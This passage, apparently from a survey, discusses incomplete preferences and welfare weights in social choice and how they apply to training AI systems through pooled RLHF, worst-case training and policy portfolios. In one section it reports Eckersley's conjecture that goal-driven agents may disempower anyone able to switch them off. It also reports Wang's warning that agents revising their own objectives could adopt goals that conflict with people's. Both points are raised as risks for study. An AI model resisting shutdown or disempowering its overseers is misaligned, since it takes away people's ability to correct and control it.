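The group ends up with x′, although it could have kept x by refusing every offer. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. The argument assumes that options no longer available do not matter. It also assumes that a set of preferences is irrational if it would lead to such a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, stresses that such conclusions are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions. He thinks that one assumption crucial to the argument for completeness is probably false.

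Petersen studies a rule that combines planning with memory. An agent compares whole plans, keeps those that no available plan beats, and excludes any plan that ranked below another at an earlier stage. In the series of four offers, the group may follow a plan that leads to x or y, but not one that leads to x′, x″ or y′. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences who follows this rule never ends up with an outcome that ranks below one it could have reached with another plan. When outcomes are uncertain, a plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable later. One version of this proof assumes that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, but a version that uses backward induction does not need this assumption.

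Petersen's rule has the same drawback as remembering rejected options, since a plan may be unacceptable because of a choice that is no longer open. Another worry is that an agent following the rule might in practice behave as if its preferences were complete. Wentworth and Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents*, part of a debate about AI systems, that avoiding such losses implies maximizing a utility function. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but it could have chosen the other.

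The reply is weaker when new options appear unexpectedly. If the group has already given up x for y and is then offered x′, it must refuse, as though it ranked y above x′. Petersen proves a limit on how many unranked pairs the group can come to treat as ranked in this way. But the proof assumes that if a is comparable with b, and b with c, then a is comparable with c. This need not hold for a range of welfare weights, so the proof does not establish the limit here. For example, x and y both rank above a state in which Ana and Ben each have 1, but x and y are unranked relative to each other.

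A group could avoid all these losses by following the status-quo rule and switching only to something strictly better. But Thornley pointed out, in reply to Wentworth and Lorell, that the group may then miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose it starts with x′ and can reach x only by first accepting y. It refuses y because y is unranked against x′, so it never reaches x, where both Ana and Ben would be better off.

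### Prizes in unknown boxes

Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) presents a puzzle about uncertain prizes that remain unranked after a small improvement. Suppose someone cannot rank a skiing holiday against a beach holiday, and still cannot when $20 is added to either one. A fair coin has decided which holiday voucher is in a large box and which is in a regular one. The large box also contains $20. The puzzle is whether the person must take the large box.

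One argument says yes, because each box has an equal chance of containing each holiday and only the large box has the extra money. The opposing argument is that, however the coin landed, the person does not prefer what is in the large box to what is in the regular one. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, shows that anyone who allows for unranked prizes must give up at least one of four principles:

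- Two options that give the same prizes with the same probabilities are equally good.
- An option that has a better result however the coin landed is better.
- If one option is better than another, and the other is equally as good as a third, then the one is better than the third.
- Nobody has to prefer one option to another if it would not have a better result however the coin landed.

Before anyone adds the $20, the boxes are equally good by the principle about equal probabilities. Adding the money improves the large box, so it is now better than the regular box. But under the final principle, the person does not have to prefer the large box.

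Doody counts Levi's rule and the rule in Sen's *Incompleteness and reasoned choice* (2004) among the views that favour the large box. Ranking by a set of weights favours the large box because it has a higher expected value under every weighting. Doody does not think this settles the matter, since people who accept the principle about equal probabilities have reason to reject the final principle, and vice versa.

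A similar conflict arises when a policy affects several people. Under the principle of negative dominance, one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) prove in *Share the Sugar* that, given plausible background assumptions, incomparability makes this principle incompatible with a weak Pareto condition for lotteries. For example, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives Ana and Ben an expected welfare of 5 each, compared with 4 each in (4, 4). The Pareto condition therefore favours the toss if expected welfare measures their prospects. Negative dominance rules out this ranking because neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) ranks above (4, 4).

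Tarsney and colleagues treat the conflict as an argument against incomparability. Someone who ranks by a set of weights can instead give up negative dominance, since Lederman also shows that it conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich set of options. Giving it up is easy if one of the weightings is correct but unknown, because the toss then has a higher expected score than (4, 4) whichever weighting it is. It is harder for someone who, like Ashraf, denies that there is an exact truth about how the options compare. That person would choose the toss while knowing that neither possible result is better than (4, 4).

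## Training AI systems against a set of stakeholder weights

Developers who train one AI system for many people also have to weigh those people against each other. Training usually means adjusting a model's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training data. If developers pool data from k groups, they minimise

λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λₖLₖ,

where Lᵢ is the average loss on group i's data and λᵢ is that group's share of the data. The shares act as weights, so a group that supplies nine tenths of the data counts nine times as much as a group that supplies the rest.

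Often nobody has chosen the stakeholder weights. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) studies systems in which many phones jointly train one model while the data stay on the phones. Participation can depend on whether a phone is charging and online, so a group's weight may depend on when its members plug in their phones.

### How pooled feedback ranks responses

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and developers fit a reward model whose scores predict the annotators' choices. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this process and describes it as "implicitly fixing tradeoffs among competing values" when annotators disagree.

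With unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score, the standard method ranks responses by their Borda scores and therefore violates independence. Suppose 60 annotators prefer response a to response b and 40 prefer b, so a ranks first. Now add a paraphrase of b that everyone ranks just below b. The Borda count gives a 120 points, b 140 and the paraphrase 40, so b ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b. Language models produce many near-duplicates, so the ranking can depend on which answers appear in several versions.

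Real reward models use the same parameters to score every response, so a model that fits most comparisons well may still violate the Pareto principle by ranking b above a when every annotator prefers a. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) presents a method that penalizes such errors directly. On a dataset of human deliberation, the method reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by 16 per cent compared with standard fitting.

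Comparisons also don't show how much each annotator would gain from the response they prefer. If the 60 annotators who prefer a would each gain 0.1 from it, and the other 40 would each gain 0.9 from b, then b has the higher total welfare, by 36 to 6. If the 60 would instead gain 0.9 each, a has the higher total, by 54 to 36. Annotators who always choose the response they prefer would make the same choices in both cases.

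### Training for the worst weighting

Mohri and colleagues proposed replacing the single weighting with a set of weightings, Λ, and minimising the loss under whichever member of the set is worst for the model:

minimize over θ the maximum over λ in Λ of Σ λᵢLᵢ(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. If Λ contains every non-negative weighting that adds up to 1, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Training then minimises the loss of the worst-served group, an approach that machine-learning researchers call group-robust optimisation.

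For example, suppose an assistant's answers can have any length h from 0 (very short) to 1 (very long). Group 1 makes up 90 per cent of users and wants short answers, so its loss is h². Group 2 wants long ones, so its loss is (1 − h)².

| Weights allowed for group 2 | Chosen length | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 | Average loss of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 only (pooling) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
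| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A real model has too many parameters to solve the problem directly, so the algorithm alternates between two small steps:

1. Change the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss at the current weights.
2. Add a small multiple of each group's loss to its weight, then move to the nearest weighting in Λ.

Suppose training starts from the pooled solution, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and losses of 0.01 and 0.81. Adding a tenth of each group's loss to its weight gives 0.901 and 0.181. The nearest weights that add up to 1 are 0.86 and 0.14. The best length at these weights is 0.14, so the next model update makes answers slightly longer. If Λ caps group 2's weight at 0.3, the weight rises until it reaches that cap. The proof that the algorithm converges assumes a convex loss, which large neural networks do not have.

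### Gaps and complete rankings

Sen's intersection ranking can use the same set of weights, but it leaves some pairs of options unranked, while worst-case training ranks every pair. In the example, the weighted loss is lowest when the length h equals group 2's weight, and rises on either side. If that weight can be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, a length of 0.1 is better than anything shorter under every weighting, and 0.3 is better than anything longer. Any two different lengths from 0.1 to 0.3 are unranked. For instance, 0.1 is better than 0.3 if group 2's weight is below 0.2, and worse if it is above.

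Worst-case training scores each length by its highest weighted loss, which is 0.25 for a length of 0.1 and 0.21 for a length of 0.3. This gives a complete ranking, with 0.3 first. But 0.3 is the best length at only one admissible weight, which is at the edge of the set.

The worst-case ranking never reverses a comparison on which all weightings agree, because if a model has a lower loss at every weighting, its highest loss is also lower. But it can turn a strict ranking into a tie. Lengths of 0.1 and 0.5 both have a highest loss of 0.25, although 0.1 has a lower loss at every admissible weight except 0.3. Like Danan's complete rule, worst-case training requires levels of loss to be comparable, as well as changes in loss. A training run has to end with some model, which is a practical reason to want a complete ranking but does not justify treating the extreme weight as the right one.

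### Max–min training from human feedback

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the worst-off rule to language models. They sorted annotators into groups with similar preferences, fitted a separate reward model for each group, and trained the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They cite Sen's monograph for the egalitarian rule, not for partial comparability. In one experiment with film reviews, most annotators wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced very positive reviews without accounting for the minority's preference.

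The method works less well when the worst-off group is also small, because its reward model then has little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, addressed this by using everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own data to learn only how it differs. They tested both methods on simulated groups. In the film-review task, the majority wanted concise reviews and the minority wanted mainly positive but also concise ones. In the mathematics task, everyone valued correct answers, but the majority preferred short solutions and the minority preferred step-by-step ones.

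| Task | Minority share of data | Minority score, max–min | Minority score, shared learning | Minority score if true rewards were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.808 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.808 |
| Mathematics | 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.415 |

Shared learning helped most when the minority supplied little data. In mathematics it did worse than ordinary max–min training at minority shares of 15 and 20 per cent, perhaps because the minority's own data were informative enough at those shares. Even at 20 per cent, both methods did much worse than training with the true rewards. The experiments used small language models and invented preferences, so they are better evidence about the effect of sparse data than about how well either method would serve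 real minorities.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) compare each group's welfare with the best it could have had, instead of with other groups' welfare. A group's distortion is its welfare under its best fixed choice, possibly a lottery, divided by the welfare it actually gets, so a distortion of 1 means the group has lost nothing. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, their algorithm saw one simulated comparison per person, and they measured welfare with held-out ratings. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose responses no alternative would beat on average.

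Some of this improvement may come from giving different groups different coffees, which Nash learning did not do. A system that had to give everyone the same answer could not use this method in the same way.

### Rewards without a common scale

Suppose two groups have average rewards of 4 and 9 under policy p, and 7 and 5 under policy q. The worst-off rule ranks q higher because its lowest reward is 5, while p's is 4. If we double the first group's scale, the rewards become 8 and 9 under p, and 14 and 5 under q, so the rule ranks p higher. An equally weighted sum ranks p higher before the doubling and q higher after it. The Pareto ranking avoids this reversal only by leaving p and q unranked.

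Annotators' choices cannot show which scale is right. The usual statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives the probability that an annotator chooses response y over response y′ as

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[r(y) − r(y′)])),

where r is the reward and β measures how reliably the annotator picks the response with the higher reward. Adding 10 to all of a group's rewards leaves every probability unchanged. So does doubling the rewards and halving β. A reward model is therefore "not an absolute measurement device", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

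Developers often set β to 1 for everyone. If group 1 then chooses y over y′ 88 per cent of the time, and group 2 chooses y′ over y 73 per cent of the time, the fitted differences in reward are about 2 and 1. Group 1 may have twice as much at stake, or its members may have read the responses more carefully. Setting β to 1 for both groups assumes that group 1 has more at stake, much as Edgeworth's unit gives more influence to people who notice finer differences.

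The worst-off rule also needs a common zero for the groups' rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues identify the worst-off group as the one whose rewards differ least between responses. This cannot be true in general unless something else fixes each group's zero, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards can make it no longer the worst off without changing those differences.

Researchers have several ways to fix a scale:

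- Brodkey and colleagues assume that everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1 and that β is the same for everyone. Halpern and colleagues report similar assumptions in other work on distortion.
- Nasipuri and colleagues limit the size of the reward model's parameters. This sets the scale of a single pooled reward, but does not compare one person's stakes with another's.
- *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds information about whether individual responses pass fixed thresholds. With two thresholds, both the zero and the unit can be recovered.

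The thresholds come closest to measuring something new, but they make groups comparable only if "good enough" means the same thing to each group. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns engineers who design systems for sharing scarce resources not to use the rescaling in relative utilitarianism, which lets irrelevant options change the ranking.

Distortion avoids part of the problem because it doesn't change when a group's rewards are rescaled. The first group's best reward is 7 and the second's is 9, so the higher of the two groups' distortions is 7/4 = 1.75 under p and 9/5 = 1.8 under q, which favours p. Doubling the first group's rewards doubles both numbers in its ratio, so p is still favoured. But adding 10 to the second group's rewards reduces its distortion under q to 19/15, or about 1.27, and the choice switches to q. Distortion therefore requires rewards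 with a meaningful zero. It also depends on which options are available, since they determine each group's best reward.

Measuring losses in a physical unit may not settle how to compare them either. Hall and colleagues discuss an electricity grid that cannot accept all the solar power its users generate. Suppose two households can supply 10 and 4 kilowatts, and the grid can take only 7. Minimising the largest cut in kilowatts takes 3.5 from each household and leaves the smaller one with 0.5, while minimising the largest cut as a share of capacity takes half from each and leaves the smaller one with 2.

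### Weights for allocating donor hearts

Normalisation also matters when people state what a system should achieve instead of comparing its responses. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. The results differed on six objectives, each scaled from 0 to 1. Each answer ruled out some weightings of the objectives. After about 40 answers on average, the remaining set was small enough to assign each respondent a single weighting. These weightings correctly predicted 76 per cent of the respondents' answers to further questions.

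The researchers then averaged the respondents' weights, which gave 0.37 for life years gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for the overall transplant rate, 0.10 for the transplant rate among biologically disadvantaged patients, 0.09 for the rate among socio-economically disadvantaged patients, and 0.04 for shorter transport distances.

Multiplying all of one person's weights by the same positive number keeps that person's ranking the same but changes their influence on the average. Zilberstein and colleagues note that averaging therefore requires a common normalisation. They use two, one that makes each person's weights add up to 1 and one that makes the squares of those weights add up to 1.

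The choice of normalisation can affect the result. Suppose Ana cares only about life years, and Ben cares equally about life years and survival. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average weights are 0.75 on life years and 0.25 on survival. If the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, Ben's weights are both 0.71, and the averages are about 0.85 and 0.35. A policy that loses 0.10 on life years and gains 0.27 on survival is worse than no change under the first normalisation and better under the second. The second normalisation gives more influence to people who care about several things.

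In simulations of nine months of 2019, a policy trained on the average weights achieved 95 per cent of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy. This improvement depends little on the exact weights, because the trained policy did better on five of the six objectives, including life years gained per donor (10.1 instead of 4.5). It did worse only on distance (731 miles instead of 610), so it scores higher under every weighting that gives distance a small enough weight.

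The weights matter more when comparing the trained policy with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most life years. That rule achieved 92 per cent of the possible score. It did slightly better than the trained policy on life years and the overall transplant rate, but gave transplants to 61 per cent of socio-economically disadvantaged patients, compared with 66 per cent under the trained policy. Someone who allowed every weighting could not rank the two policies. The average of 26 academics' weights does rank them, but patients and surgeons might weigh the objectives differently.

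### Caution, averages and small groups

Critics of worst-case training point out that it can harm many people to help a few. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists lower average utility among the limitations of robust training on preferences. In the answer-length example, allowing every weighting raised the average loss from 0.09 to 0.25. Someone who gives priority to the worst off may accept that increase, and a narrower set of weightings makes it smaller. With group 2's weight limited to 0.3, the average loss was only 0.13, and group 2's loss still fell from 0.81 to 0.49.

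The trade-off is harder to defend when a group does badly for reasons that training cannot change. In an example from Mohri and colleagues, a model predicts a label of 0 or 1 for members of two equally sized groups. The label is always 1 in group 1, but is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in group 2. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct label.

| | Probability given to label 1 | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 |
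|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 3/4 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Worst-case training | 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Lowest possible loss for each group | – | 0 | 0.69 |

Mohri and colleagues use the example to show that pooling can leave one group worse off than necessary, however much data there is. But the example also supports the critics. Under pooled training, group 2's loss was already within 0.15 of the lowest possible for that group, while group 1's was 0.29 above its own lowest. Worst-case training then more than doubled group 1's loss, even though group 1 had more to gain from a better model. Measuring each group against its own best result, as Brodkey and colleagues do, avoids this mistake.

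Small groups also make estimates less reliable. According to *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021), the accuracy guarantee for worst-case training over all weightings depends on the smallest sample from any participant, so it is weak when each phone supplies only a few hundred examples. A group that looks worst off may just have an unlucky sample. Mohri and colleagues suggest merging similar participants into larger clusters, which makes estimates more reliable but can hide a badly served minority within a cluster. Shared learning keeps the groups separate, but the mathematics results show that it does not always help.

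Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm also allows groups to overlap. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations of memberships, and a separate model for each would have very little data. The algorithm instead learns one policy for all the groups, and the amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But for the same guaranteed precision, a group that makes up 1 per cent of users requires about ten times as many comparisons in total as a group that makes up 10 per cent.

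## AI systems that keep a set of policies instead of one

Worst-case training starts with a set of weightings but still ends with one model. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) went further and argued that AI systems should not use a single exact objective for high-stakes decisions about human lives. Examples include autonomous weapons, risk assessments in criminal courts, and software that helps to allocate doctors' time. The argument relies on impossibility theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

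### A cycle of populations

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several of these theorems. One of the simplest leads to a contradiction between four populations.

| Population | Number of people | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 million | 100 |
| b | The same 1 million, plus 999 million others | 101 for the first group, 1 for the others |
| c | 1 billion | 2 |
| d | 1 billion | 3 |

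Four plausible conditions compare them:

1. b is at least as good as a, because everyone in a gains and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. c is at least as good as b, because it is perfectly equal and the very many people with the worst lives gain.
3. d is better than c, because everyone is better off.
4. a is at least as good as d, because excellent lives for some are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

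The first three conditions together rank d above a, which contradicts the fourth. A system with an exact objective ranks all four populations, so it must violate at least one condition.

Developers could let the system learn its objective from people's choices, but Eckersley replies that those choices would reflect the same conflicting intuitions. They could also give up one condition, as many population ethicists do. Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while there is so little agreement about which one to give up, and prefers an objective that leaves some pairs unranked. Leaving only a and d unranked is not enough, because the other three comparisons still imply that d is better than a. The system could instead leave a unranked against b, c and d, while ranking d above c and c at least as high as b.

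This solution also has a drawback. The fourth condition requires a to be at least as good as d, and a system that leaves the pair unranked does not meet that requirement. The system contradicts none of the conditions, but it fails to satisfy two of them. Someone who is sure of the fourth condition could reasonably prefer to drop one of the others and keep a complete ranking.

Eckersley also considers giving each comparison a probability. In a cycle of n steps, at least one condition then has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. Suppose the system gives equal probability to four complete rankings, each of which violates a different condition. Each condition then holds with a probability of 75 per cent, so a system that always followed the more probable comparison would go round the whole cycle. Eckersley suggests choosing the action most likely to be best only if its probability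 exceeds the next highest by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. Here each population comes first in one of the four rankings, so all four are tied and the system would ask for supervision.

The theorem applies only to choices that affect who exists. If the same people exist whatever the system does, an exact weighted sum of their welfare does not produce this cycle. In that case, the reason to use a range of weights for Ana and Ben is that nobody can justify exact ones. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom and knowledge, and points to impossibility theorems about fairness.

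Eckersley conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with exact, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only to those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. This exception is a serious problem because it can include anyone able to switch the system off, which threatens almost any objective the system might have. If staying on scores higher under every admissible weighting, a range of weights gives the system no reason to accept shutdown.

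### A best policy for every weighting

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. For problems with several objectives, researchers often compute a convex coverage set, which contains at least one best policy for every weighting of the objectives. All its members are weight-supported, but when several policies tie for best, the set may need only one of them.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, recommend keeping a set of policies when the weights are unknown or a committee cannot agree on them. Planners may be unable to put a value on a beautiful view but still be able to choose between finished transport plans, one of which blocks it. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that fixing the weights in advance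 leaves engineers making decisions that belong to others, such as a government that manages a reservoir. Engineers also have to guess how the weights will affect the results, since doubling the reward for electricity does not necessarily double the output.

If each objective is one person's welfare, the weights are welfare weights. Suppose a system could follow any of six policies.

| Policy | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Ana's share of the total weight when the policy is best |
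|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | Never |

If every weighting is admissible, the coverage set contains policies 1 to 5. If neither person can count more than four times as much as the other, policies 2, 3 and 4 are enough. If that limit is lowered to 1.5 times, policy 3 alone is enough.

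Developers can find the set without training a policy for every weighting. They first train at the two extremes, which gives policies 1 and 5. These policies score the same when Ana's share is 0.5, so the developers train there next and get policy 3. Policy 3 ties with policy 5 at 0.3 and with policy 1 at 0.7, and training at those shares gives policies 4 and 2. Four more runs, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, produce nothing better, and the search ends after nine runs. The developers can stop then because the best possible score at a weighting between two others is never higher than the corresponding weighted average of the best scores at those two. For example, the best score is 7 at both 0.4 and 0.6, so no policy can score more than 7 at 0.5.

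The coverage set omits policy 6, although no other policy is at least as good for both people. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who prefers a similar compromise, a site with some of each of two minerals, because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. Policy 6 does worse than a mixture of other policies, like the equal split of (4, 4) in the earlier example. Defending it requires a social welfare function other than a weighted sum.

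People may also weight objectives such as cost and pollution differently. The coverage set then contains a best policy for each person, which makes it a suitable starting point for a compromise, according to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019).

### Small portfolios

A coverage set can be too large to train or inspect. A portfolio is a smaller set that contains a nearly best policy for every weighting. In the example, either policy 2 or policy 4 achieves at least 90 per cent of the best score at every weighting. This portfolio leaves out policy 3, which is best when Ana and Ben have equal weights. Choosing policy 2 instead would lower the score at equal weights by only 7 per cent, but it would reduce Ben's welfare from 7 to 4.

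In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) built portfolios of policies for a family of social welfare functions. The family is Atkinson's formula with every degree of inequality aversion, from average welfare to the welfare of the worst off. The algorithm first trains the best policy near the worst-off end. It then lowers inequality aversion as far as it can while that policy still achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible welfare, and trains the next policy at that point. The guaranteed limit on the number of policies depends on that fraction and on the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, but not on the number of people.

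The table gives the lowest fraction of the best possible welfare that each portfolio achieved across the family.

| Problem | One policy | Three policies | Largest portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a simulated disaster | 71% | 94% | 100%, with 5 policies |
| Health workers' calls in an Indian maternal health programme | 92% | 98% | 100%, with 7 policies |
| A simulated taxi serving four routes | 66% | 97% | 99%, with 10 policies |

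Three policies picked at random achieved only 54 to 59 per cent. These results are encouraging, but the algorithm chose from a finite collection of policies trained beforehand. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best policy for each function, which may not happen in practice. An eight-policy portfolio for the taxi reached 87 per cent, short of the 90 per cent target.

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models, with weights on qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness instead of on people. The proven limit on portfolio size grows exponentially with the number of qualities, but in four experiments the largest portfolios had only three to six policies. In one experiment, the search required training 11 or 12 models, compared with 14,911 for a full grid of weightings.

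Evenly spaced weights can fill places in a portfolio with policies that behave almost identically. When a user asked whether it was wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model with equal weights on two qualities gave almost the same answer as one that used only the second. The algorithm instead selected weights of about 0.7 and 0.3, which produced a clearly different answer. Developers could use the same method for groups of people, with a reward model for each group, but they would first have to put the groups' rewards on a common scale.

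### Matching the spread of opinion

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep a set of reward models without sorting annotators into groups. Each model has a share, and the shares add up to 1. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the models that score one response higher have a total share equal to the proportion of annotators who prefer it. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, the models that score the blunt answer higher should have shares that add up to 0.7.

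Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, but a small set can come close. Halving the average squared error requires at most about twice as many models. In experiments, the sets had lower errors than the best possible single reward model.

A calibrated set may still contain viewpoints that nobody holds. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses in the order a, b, c and the other half in the order c, b, a, so that every pair splits evenly. Every pair would also split evenly if half ranked them b, a, c and half c, a, b. We cannot tell these two populations apart from pairwise comparisons that don't record which annotator made them.

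Calibration also serves a different purpose from Sen's construction. In a perfectly calibrated set, all the models agree on a pair exactly when all the annotators do, so their shared rankings form the Pareto ranking of the annotators' preferences. Ranking more pairs requires excluding some models. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove models that disagree unusually often with the population while keeping the set nearly calibrated. The remaining models can agree on more pairs, but this also excludes unpopular views, and an unpopular view about welfare weights may be reasonable.

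They suggest that a system could show several answers or combine them, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to its share. These options suit a personal assistant better than a hospital that needs one policy for all its patients.

### Asking, waiting or picking

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, proposes giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. The agent chooses an option if all the models favour it, and treats the choice as hard if they disagree. It could then hand the choice to a person, pick arbitrarily, or revise its own objectives until it prefers one option. Wang warns that revising its objectives could lead an agent to adopt goals that conflict with people's. Wang does not test the proposal.

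Asking people works only if they can say that they don't know how to rank the options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies an assistant that can act, defer to a person or do nothing. The assistant learns what the person wants from their choices. Someone forced to choose between options they cannot compare may choose one today and the other tomorrow. The assistant may interpret this as irrationality, which gives it less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that assistants must allow for incomplete preferences and for uncertainty about what people want. Wang doubts that most respondents could reliably distinguish options they cannot compare from options they are unsure or indifferent about.

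It also matters whom the system asks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the example of a system that runs a city's electricity grid. If the system let one person decide whether to shut it down, many people could suffer or die. For choices like this, using an authorised process with several people and a right of appeal would be safer than asking whoever is at the keyboard.

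No study appears to have measured what an AI system does when a set of welfare weights leaves its options unranked. The closest evidence is about indecision in general. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked people and language models to choose between patients, with a coin toss as an explicit option, and measured how often each expressed indecision. People frequently avoided a definite choice when the considerations were closely balanced. But Halevy and colleagues found that people may also toss a coin because they are indifferent.

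### The price of leaving options unranked

Asking takes time, and Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. The range of weights can help decide when a question is worth the delay. In the six-policy example, suppose the ratio bound is 2, so Ana's share of the weight lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Policy 3 always scores 7, and no policy scores above 7⅓ at any admissible weighting. Learning the exact weight could therefore improve the score by at most a third of a unit, and if asking would lower the score by more than that, the system should use policy 3. If there is no exact weight to learn, the purpose of asking is instead to let someone with authority decide.

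Waiting for an answer, like the status-quo rule, favours whatever is already in place. A time limit would help, but somebody must choose what happens when it expires, and that default may determine the outcome in many cases.

Whoever sets the range influences both which policy the system chooses and when it asks for guidance. An official who favours Ana could set the range for her share of the weight at 0.65 to 0.75, and the system would then choose policy 2 every time without asking anyone. Widening the range gives more power to whoever answers the system's questions. If the same official sets the range and answers the questions, a wide range may look modest, but it leaves most of the difficult decisions to that official.
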